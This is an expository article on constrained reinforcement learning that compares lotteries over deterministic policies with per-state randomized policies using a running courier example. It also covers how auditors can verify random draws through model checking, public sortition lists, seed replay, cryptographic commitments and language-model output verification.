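The policies in NPG-PD choose actions at random, so a mixture of them randomizes both once per episode and at each state. Suppose the courier draws one of two past policies with equal probability. One never chooses "fast", and the other chooses it with probability 0.2 at each step. The expected cost is again 1. The variance is 0.8 within policies and 1 between them, for a total of 1.8, compared with 0.9 for fresh draws and 9 for the original lottery. The chance of a cost above 1 is 31.2%, higher than under either method alone.

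### Two early algorithms that return mixtures

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) presents an algorithm that learns from recorded data instead of letting the agent explore. In each round, it uses repeated regression to estimate each action's long-term loss, which is the objective plus weighted constraint terms. The new policy takes the action with the lowest estimated loss in each state. A second regression estimates the policy's expected performance on the objective and each constraint. The algorithm then updates the weights, and it stops when it can show that the average policy is close enough to optimal.

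The output is an equal mixture of all the policies produced so far, and the agent draws one of them before it acts. Because each policy is deterministic, this is an ex ante lottery in the strict sense. The bound on the number of rounds grows as $1/\omega^2$, where $\omega$ is the stopping tolerance, so halving the tolerance can quadruple the number of policies in the mixture.

The first experiment used an 8-by-8 grid of ice with holes. The data came from 5,000 runs of a policy that often took bad actions. The limit on the rate of falling into a hole was 0.1, about 75% of the rate in the data. The learned mixture stayed within the limit and reached the goal almost as often as an agent trained online without the constraint.

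In the second experiment, a simulated racing car had to drive fast without braking too often or straying too far from the centre of the lane. The algorithm learned from camera images in about 1,500 recorded drives. Each limit was 75% of the level an unconstrained driver reached. The mixture violated the braking limit in the first few rounds but later satisfied both constraints. Some of its policies may still have braked too often.

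Le and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants a single policy can pick the one with the best estimated performance. For the courier, this would mean "always careful" or "always fast", so the designer would either give up all the reward or violate the constraint.

A small linear program could use the same estimates to shorten the mixture by choosing new weights for the stored policies. With $K$ limits, an optimal solution needs at most $K+1$ of these policies. If the estimates are accurate, the shorter mixture does at least as well as the equally weighted one.

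*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) allows a wider range of constraints. Each step produces several measurements, such as distance travelled or whether the agent hit a rock, and the vector of their expected discounted totals must lie in a convex target set. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Mixing two policies gives expected totals on the segment between theirs, so mixtures suit this problem.

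The APPROPO algorithm treats learning as a game. One player chooses weights that penalize the current distance from the target set, and the other trains a policy against those weights with any standard learning method. After $T$ rounds, the distance achieved by the average of the policies is within order $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the smallest possible, apart from errors in training and measurement. APPROPO returns this average as a mixture that draws one policy per episode. It also stores past policies and reuses one if it performs well enough under the new weights, so the mixture may contain fewer than $T$ distinct policies.

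Miryoosefi and colleagues tested APPROPO on a small grid world in which a Mars rover must reach a goal while keeping the discounted probability of hitting a rock at or below 0.2. Over 25 training runs, APPROPO satisfied this constraint and reached about the same reward as RCPO, an earlier primal-dual method, after about 8,000 steps of experience. It could also enforce a diversity constraint requiring the rover's visits to be close to uniform over part of the grid. Because this constraint applies to expected visits, a mixture of policies that each follow one narrow route could satisfy it.

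### Convergence of the final policy

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, want the last policy to be good by itself. They object that guarantees for an average or mixture of policies can hold even when the individual policies oscillate and violate the constraint. They also criticize some older methods for guaranteeing convergence only eventually, so it can be arbitrarily slow. Other methods update the policy and the Lagrange multiplier at very different speeds, which makes them hard to tune.

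The objection about averages is strongest when someone deploys the last policy, or when the agent learns on a real system and has to run every policy along the way. If the agent draws a policy from the mixture, the average guarantee describes its expected performance.

The first algorithm, RPG-PD, adds two small terms to the objective so that it has a unique solution: an entropy term that rewards randomness in the agent's actions, and a quadratic term in the Lagrange multiplier. A parameter $\tau$ controls the size of both.

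For the courier, the entropy term replaces the sudden switch between "fast" and "careful" with a gradual one. At price $\lambda$, the best probability $p$ of choosing "fast" satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1-\lambda}{\tau}.$$

The quadratic term makes the multiplier $\lambda$ settle where the expected cost exceeds the limit by $\tau\lambda$. With $\tau = 0.05$, the policy is stable at $p \approx 0.106$, but its expected cost is about 1.06, slightly over the limit of 1. A designer can bring the expected cost down to 1 by giving the algorithm a limit of about 0.944. Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable safety margin of this kind can remove the violation in general.

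RPG-PD gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal reward and of satisfying the constraint after about $1/\varepsilon^6$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. This guarantee is much weaker than the one for averages, which is about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. For an accuracy of 0.1, ignoring constants, that is a million rounds instead of a hundred. When there are too many states to list, a version with approximate value estimates has the same rate if the approximation errors are small enough.

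The second algorithm, OPG-PD, keeps the original objective. In each round, it takes a trial step in both the policy and the Lagrange multiplier, using the previous gradients. It then computes new gradients at the trial point and uses them for the real step. This damps the oscillation because each policy update uses an estimate of the multiplier's next value.

OPG-PD's distance from the set of optimal solutions shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, so the number of rounds needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ grows only with a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The proof requires that all optimal policies have the same state-visit frequencies and that an episode can start in any state. The constant factor depends on the problem and may be very close to 1, so the faster rate doesn't guarantee fast learning in a particular environment.

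In a small experiment, Ding and colleagues compared both algorithms with NPG-PD and with PID Lagrangian, which adjusts the Lagrange multiplier using a method from control engineering. All four used the same step size.

| Method | Oscillation | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| OPG-PD | Almost none | Meets the constraint, highest reward |
| RPG-PD | At first, then fades | Meets the constraint, slightly lower reward |
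| NPG-PD | Continues | Violates the constraint |
| PID Lagrangian | Almost none | Far from optimal |

OPG-PD also converged steadily at all three step sizes tested, and fastest at the largest. These curves track expected values, so they don't show how the cost varies between runs of the final policy.

Searching for a good final policy also determines the form of the result. The courier's only optimal stationary policy chooses "fast" with probability 0.1 at every step, so a stationary policy that converges to an optimum must randomize at each state.

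A guarantee for the last policy doesn't cover the policies that the agent tries during training. The guarantee for OPSE-LCMDP, a 2025 algorithm by Kitamura and colleagues, covers those too, but the algorithm needs a safe policy to start from.

### Drawing parameters or adding noise to actions

In many control problems, an action is a number, such as a speed or a motor force. A deterministic policy uses adjustable parameters to compute the action from the state. To learn, the agent has to vary either the parameters or the actions.

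With parameter draws, the agent learns a probability distribution over parameters, called a hyperpolicy. It draws one set of parameters before each episode and keeps it throughout, so this is a lottery over deterministic policies. After many episodes, the learner shifts the distribution towards parameters that led to high total reward. With action noise, the agent also keeps its parameters fixed during the episode but adds a new random number to each action, which gives a per-state randomized policy. The learner makes actions more likely if good results followed them.

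Suppose the courier can choose any speed between 0 and 1, with a reward and a cost per step equal to the speed. A constant speed of 0.1 then earns a total reward of 1 at a total cost of 1, so the best policy no longer needs randomness. While learning, the courier might vary the speed around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The expected total cost is still 1, whether the courier draws one speed per episode or draws a speed independently at each step. The standard deviation of the total cost is 0.2 with one draw per episode and about 0.063 with a draw at each step.

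In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the designer switches off the randomness at the end of training and deploys the underlying deterministic policy. Their analysis covers both stochastic policies and hyperpolicies. The choice between the two affects the runs during training, but the deployed policy makes no random draws in either case.

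Removing the noise can change the expected cost. In the courier's case, the expected cost stays at 1 because the cost is proportional to the speed and the noise averages out. If the cost grows with the square of the speed, removing the noise lowers the expected cost. If the cost levels off at higher speeds, removing the noise raises the expected cost and can make a policy that was exactly at its limit exceed it.

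The approach also depends on a good deterministic policy existing. The original courier can only be fast or careful, and its best per-state policy chooses "careful" 90% of the time. Always taking the more likely action would make the courier always careful, which satisfies the constraint but earns nothing.

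## What an auditor can check

An auditor can inspect a policy before deployment, check the record of one episode, or test over many episodes whether the agent draws with the stated probabilities. A lottery over a few deterministic policies is easier to inspect in advance, and a single episode can show that the agent followed none of them. But testing the probabilities often takes fewer episodes when the agent randomizes at each state.

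### Inspection before deployment

A small lottery is a short list of deterministic policies, each with a probability. The auditor can test every policy separately. For the courier, running each policy once is enough to work out the lottery's expected cost.

A per-state policy has no such list, but an auditor who knows the transition probabilities can still analyse it exactly. With fixed action probabilities, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) presents a method that automates this analysis for trained policies. The method builds a model from the MDP, the policy and a property written in a formal logic, such as a limit on the probability of reaching a bad state. The program Storm then checks whether the property holds.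 If the state also records the cost so far, an exact analysis of this kind gives the courier's 26.4% chance of a cost above 1 without any trial runs.

The list shows which policies the agent may follow for a whole episode, including any that violate the limit on their own, and the owner can veto a policy before it runs. The owner can also change the lottery's probabilities without repeating the tests. But changing an action probability in a per-state policy can alter how often the agent visits every state, so the auditor has to redo the analysis. When the model is known, the list doesn't make the averages more accurate.

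The list also helps when the auditor doesn't know the model and has to rely on trial runs. Suppose the auditor wants to estimate the stay-or-quit agent's expected cost of 5 with a standard error of 0.5. Running the 50/50 lottery takes 280 episodes. Testing the two policies separately takes about 90 runs of "always stay" and hardly any of "always quit", which always has a cost of zero, because this removes the variance between policies from the estimate. The list therefore saves about 190 runs compared with testing the lottery as a whole, but only about 10 compared with testing the matching per-state policy, which needs 100.

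These advantages depend on the list of policies being short. A learning algorithm that stores one neural network per training round can return a probability distribution over hundreds of them, and nobody can inspect the $2^{32}$ programs that a 32-bit seed can select.

### Public lotteries over citizens' panels

Organizers of citizens' assemblies have tried a lottery that the public can inspect. A citizens' assembly is a randomly chosen panel of residents who deliberate on a public policy question. The organizers invite thousands of people, and an algorithm draws the panel from those who volunteer, subject to quotas for characteristics such as age and gender. A complete panel corresponds to a deterministic policy, and a volunteer's probability of selection corresponds to an expected visit count.

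In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) object that the usual algorithms draw the panel out of public view, so observers can't even verify that a given volunteer had any chance of selection. They want observers to understand each person's probability of selection, and to verify that the organizers used it, without reasoning in depth about probability.

To select an assembly, organizers can publish an anonymized list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and draw the three digits of the winning number from lottery machines in public. A volunteer who appears on 120 of the panels can see that their chance of selection is 12%. Organizers in Michigan used much the same procedure in 2020.

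Restricting the draw to $m$ equally likely panels could make the selection probabilities less fair. Flanigan and colleagues prove that for panels of $k$ people, there is always a list of $m$ panels that changes nobody's probability by more than $k/m$. For 1,000 panels of 30 people, this limit is 3 percentage points. In 11 real selection problems, their best lists of 1,000 panels lowered the smallest selection probability by at most 0.21 percentage points.

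A short list of panels can still have undesirable correlations. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) note that the standard method for equalizing selection probabilities uses only a few panels, so some volunteers may nearly always be selected together. Many distributions over panels give the same individual probabilities, and they propose choosing the most random one, measured by entropy.

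They compared the two approaches on real data, aiming for the same selection probabilities in both. The maximum-entropy panels contained about 10% more distinct combinations of characteristics. In another test, they removed one set of quotas, such as those for age, and checked how often the panels still met them by chance. The standard method often had no chance of meeting them. As with the courier's expected visit counts, an auditor who looked only at individual selection probabilities would miss both differences.

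A public draw is harder to combine with maximum entropy, because a choice from $m$ panels has an entropy of at most $\log m$. De Azevedo and Gölz suggest sampling $m$ panels independently, publishing them and drawing one at random. The two stages together are equivalent to a single draw from the full distribution. But the published list reproduces the intended probabilities less accurately than a list built for that purpose. With 1,000 volunteers, keeping every deviation within 2.5 percentage points with 99% confidence takes 10,000 panels.

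### Checking one recorded run

Suppose the courier's log shows a fast step followed by nine careful ones. If the log is accurate, the courier did not follow the two-policy lottery, because each of the lottery's policies repeats one action throughout. The auditor doesn't need to know the result of the draw or the odds. If the lottery includes more policies, the auditor can cross off every policy that would have acted differently in some state the agent visited. If none remain, the agent did not follow the lottery.

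Passing this test proves much less than failing it. Ten careful steps are consistent with a lottery that drew "always careful", but the operator may have chosen that policy on purpose. An optimal lottery may also contain two policies that differ in only one state, and a run that never visits that state is consistent with both.

Under the courier's per-state policy, every sequence of fast and careful steps has positive probability, so no sequence by itself proves a violation. An extreme sequence can still be strong evidence, since ten fast steps in a row have a probability of 1 in 10 billion. But about 16 in 10,000 honest runs have five or more fast steps, so an auditor who sees one such run can't tell whether the courier was unlucky or cheated.

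An auditor can learn more from a single run if the per-state policy randomizes in only one state, which can be the case for an optimal policy with one cost limit. In every other state, any action except the prescribed one proves a violation.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) discusses the difficulty of checking government decisions that involve chance, such as selecting taxpayers for an audit. It gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99 times out of 100. A decision based on tails can't be shown to be improper, because tails is supposed to come up occasionally. A corrupt official can therefore choose the result and claim that it was random.

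### Replaying a run from its seed

Kroll and colleagues recommend computing every random choice from a small recorded seed. A program with a fixed seed is deterministic, so an auditor who has the seed can repeat the draws and compare them with what the agent did.

For the lottery, the auditor computes one number between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.1, the courier should have been fast at every step, and otherwise careful at every step. For the per-state policy, the auditor computes ten numbers, one for each step. The courier should have been fast at the steps where the number is below 0.1 and careful at the others. The auditor can then check whether each of the ten actions matches the draws, even in an episode that would prove nothing without them.

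The auditor needs to know how the program turns the seed into random draws, since different methods can give different actions. The log contains the states the agent observed, so the auditor doesn't need to recreate the environment.

A cryptographic commitment prevents the operator from changing the log or the seed after the run. The operator publishes a short string that hides the policy and the seed, and later reveals them together with an opening key. Anyone can then check that both match the published string.

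An operator can still refuse to open a commitment or claim to have lost the key, which shows that something is wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish the operator and assume the worst about the missing contents. They also describe zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a committed policy, applied to committed inputs, gives a committed result, without revealing the policy, inputs or result. This lets the public verify a decision even if the policy or the data must stay secret.

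### Stopping an operator from redrawing

A commitment doesn't stop the operator from trying many seeds beforehand and committing to a favourite. An operator who wants the courier's lottery to select "always fast" needs ten attempts on average. With fresh draws, finding a seed that gives five or more fast steps takes about 600 attempts. Kroll and colleagues point out that a computer can try thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes, while a machine with numbered balls produces only a few per hour.

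The seed must therefore depend on something random that the operator doesn't control and learns only after making the commitment. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes such a procedure for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports:

1. Before the checkpoint opens, the TSA picks a secret random number $R$ and publishes a commitment to it.
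2. Officials then roll dice in public to get a second number, $S$.
3. The sum $K = R + S$ is the key for the day. The key and a passenger's name together determine whether officers search that passenger.
4. At the end of the day, the TSA reveals $R$, and passengers can check the decisions.

The TSA has to choose $R$ before the officials roll the dice, because otherwise it could choose $R$ to get whatever key it wanted. Keeping $R$ secret during the day prevents passengers from working out in advance who will be searched.

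Public sources of randomness can fail too. An employee of a US lottery association was convicted of installing software on the computer that drew the winning numbers. The 1969 draft lottery favoured some birth months over others without any tampering. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend combining several sources, such as a value from a trusted third party and one from the person affected by the decision. With a suitable protocol, the result is unpredictable as long as at least one participant supplies a truly random value.

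An operator who can't choose the draws may still choose which decision each draw is used for. Suppose the courier's owner knows that the fourth of the next ten draws will be "always fast" and saves it for a favoured customer. Every draw is genuine, but the customer didn't get fast delivery by chance. Kroll and colleagues suggest fixing the order of decisions before anyone picks the seed, or including in each draw an identifier that the operator can't change. An auditor should also ask for a record of every numbered episode, so that the operator can't abandon an unwelcome run and start again.

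Kroll and colleagues apply these ideas to the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the United States offers 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. The lottery's software appeared to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. Programming errors also led to incorrect results for 2012. Publishing all the data would violate the applicants' privacy.

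In the proposed redesign, the State Department would commit to its software and to the applications, and use a seed it couldn't control, such as one from a public ceremony. It would then publish a zero-knowledge proof that the software, applied to these applications, produced the announced winners. The department would need further methods, like those used in secure electronic voting, to show that no applicants were fictitious.

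Kim (2017) argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to the article, that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code. Likewise, in the courier example, a perfect replay shows that the owner followed the lottery, but not that a 10% chance of "always fast" was acceptable.

### Replaying a language model's output

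Language models usually randomize at each state. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word, which the program draws from the model's probabilities. Customers who use a model through another company can't easily tell whether that company runs the advertised version or a cheaper one with less precise numbers.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check this by replaying the output with a shared seed. For each possible token $i$, the model computes a score $\ell_i$. The program adds random noise $g_i$, multiplied by a temperature $T$ that controls how random the output is, and picks the token with the largest value of

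$$\ell_i + T g_i.$$

The seed determines the noise, so the company and the verifier add the same noise to their scores. They can choose different tokens only if their scores differ. For each token in the output, the verifier measures how far that token's value falls below the value of the token the verifier would have chosen. If the two tokens are the same, the difference is zero.

An auditor can't require an exact match, because computers round numbers differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times and always picked the highest-scoring token, yet produced 80 different outputs. Drawing one deterministic policy per episode therefore doesn't prevent rounding from affecting the replay.

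In tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The verifier averages the differences over many tokens, and 300 were enough to distinguish the correct model almost perfectly from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers. The verifier evaluates each token given the text the company actually produced, so one mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. Small changes were harder to detect when the hardware varied. For one of the two models tested across different types of graphics processor, the method had difficulty distinguishing a temperature of 1.1 from the correct value of 1.0.

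*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that aims for exact replay by controlling the hardware and software. The operator records the seed and the sampling rule in a receipt. In the developers' own test, two machines with the same type of processor produced identical results in all 10,000 runs. A different type gave slightly different scores, so the verifier needs the same type of processor as the operator.

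Other methods test only whether the output is statistically consistent with the model's probabilities. They don't need a shared seed, but many outputs can pass, just as many of the courier's episodes fit the same per-state policy. Replaying a seed leaves much less room for deviation. But it can't show that the company used the first seed it tried, so someone else has to choose the seed or contribute to it.

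### Testing the probabilities over many runs

An auditor without the seeds can still test whether the agent draws with the right probabilities. Suppose the courier's owner has secretly raised the probability of "fast" from 0.1 to 0.2. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the change and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. By the usual normal approximation, the required number of independent draws is

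$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} + 0.842\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8}}{0.2 - 0.1}\right)^2 \approx 69.$$

The auditor needs 69 episodes for the lottery, which makes one draw per episode, but only about 7 when there is a fresh draw at each of ten steps. Smaller changes take far more data, but the ratio stays at about ten to one.

| Change in the probability of "fast" | Lottery episodes | Episodes with fresh draws |
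|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 69 | 7 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | About 250 | About 25 |
| 0.1 to 0.11 | About 5,700 | About 570 |

The advantage of fresh draws depends on how often the agent visits a state where it randomizes. If there is only one such state and the agent visits it once per episode, both methods provide one draw per episode. If the agent reaches that state in only half of all episodes, an auditor checking fresh draws needs twice as many episodes. An auditor checking the lottery also needs twice as many unless the log records which policy the agent drew, because the listed policies may behave identically in all other states.

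The test also assumes the draws are independent. Suppose an auditor treats the 70 steps of seven episodes as 70 separate draws and raises the alarm at 12 or more fast steps. If the courier draws afresh at each step, this gives a false alarm less than 5% of the time. But if the courier follows the two-policy lottery with the correct odds, the alarm goes off whenever two or more of the seven episodes are fast, which happens 15% of the time.

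The auditor should therefore also check the form of randomization. A single mixed episode rules out the two-policy lottery. Three unmixed episodes in a row have only about a 4% probability if actions are drawn afresh at each state.

If the agent draws one policy for its whole deployment, the auditor of that deployment sees only one draw, however many episodes there are. One draw is not enough to distinguish a probability of 0.1 from 0.2 with any confidence, so the auditor has to witness the draw or verify the seed.

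### Predicting the rest of an episode

The same property makes a lottery easy to check and easy to predict. Under the two-policy lottery, an observer who sees the courier's first action knows the other nine. If the courier draws afresh at each state, the first action gives no information about the rest. The observer's best guess is then that all nine are careful, which is right only 38.7% of the time.

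Predictability matters when someone can exploit it. Kroll and colleagues note that tax authorities and security officers randomize to prevent people from gaming the system. If the Los Angeles transit patrols followed routes drawn at the start of a shift, a fare evader who recognized the route could tell others where the officers would go next. De Azevedo and Gölz similarly mention that unpredictability makes it harder to bribe members of a citizens' assembly before the draw.

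Entropy measures how much is left to learn. The table compares the courier's two methods with the lottery over ten plans that are each fast at exactly one step. The courier needs a clock to follow those plans. All three methods choose "fast" with the same probability at every step.

| Method | Entropy of the episode, in bits | Average entropy after the first action |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery over two policies | 0.47 | 0 |
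| Lottery over ten one-fast-step plans | 3.32 | 2.85 |
| Fresh draw at each step | 4.69 | 4.22 |

Fresh draws have the highest possible entropy for these step probabilities, because any dependence between steps would help an observer predict one from another. The ten-plan lottery always costs exactly 1, but an observer who has seen the fast step knows the rest will be careful. A designer who wants less variation in cost may therefore have to accept more predictable behaviour.

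Drawing one policy per episode doesn't always make an agent's actions more predictable than randomizing at each state. If the two possible policies differ in only one state, and the agent visits that state at most once, its actions reveal no more than if it had randomized there. But the result of the draw exists from the start of the episode, so someone could leak it before the agent reaches that state.

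Seeds also make per-state policies vulnerable to leaks, since anyone who has the seed and knows the policy can compute the action for any state at any step. A public draw before the episode gives everyone this information. The TSA procedure avoids this by combining the public dice with a secret number and revealing that number only at the end of the day. For a courier or a patrol, the operator could similarly reveal the seed after the episode.

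Some results have to stay secret even then. *Accountable Algorithms*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, considers a checkpoint that searches everyone on a secret list and 5% of other passengers at random. Cryptographic methods can let a passenger verify that the decision was correct without learning whether it was due to the list or to chance.
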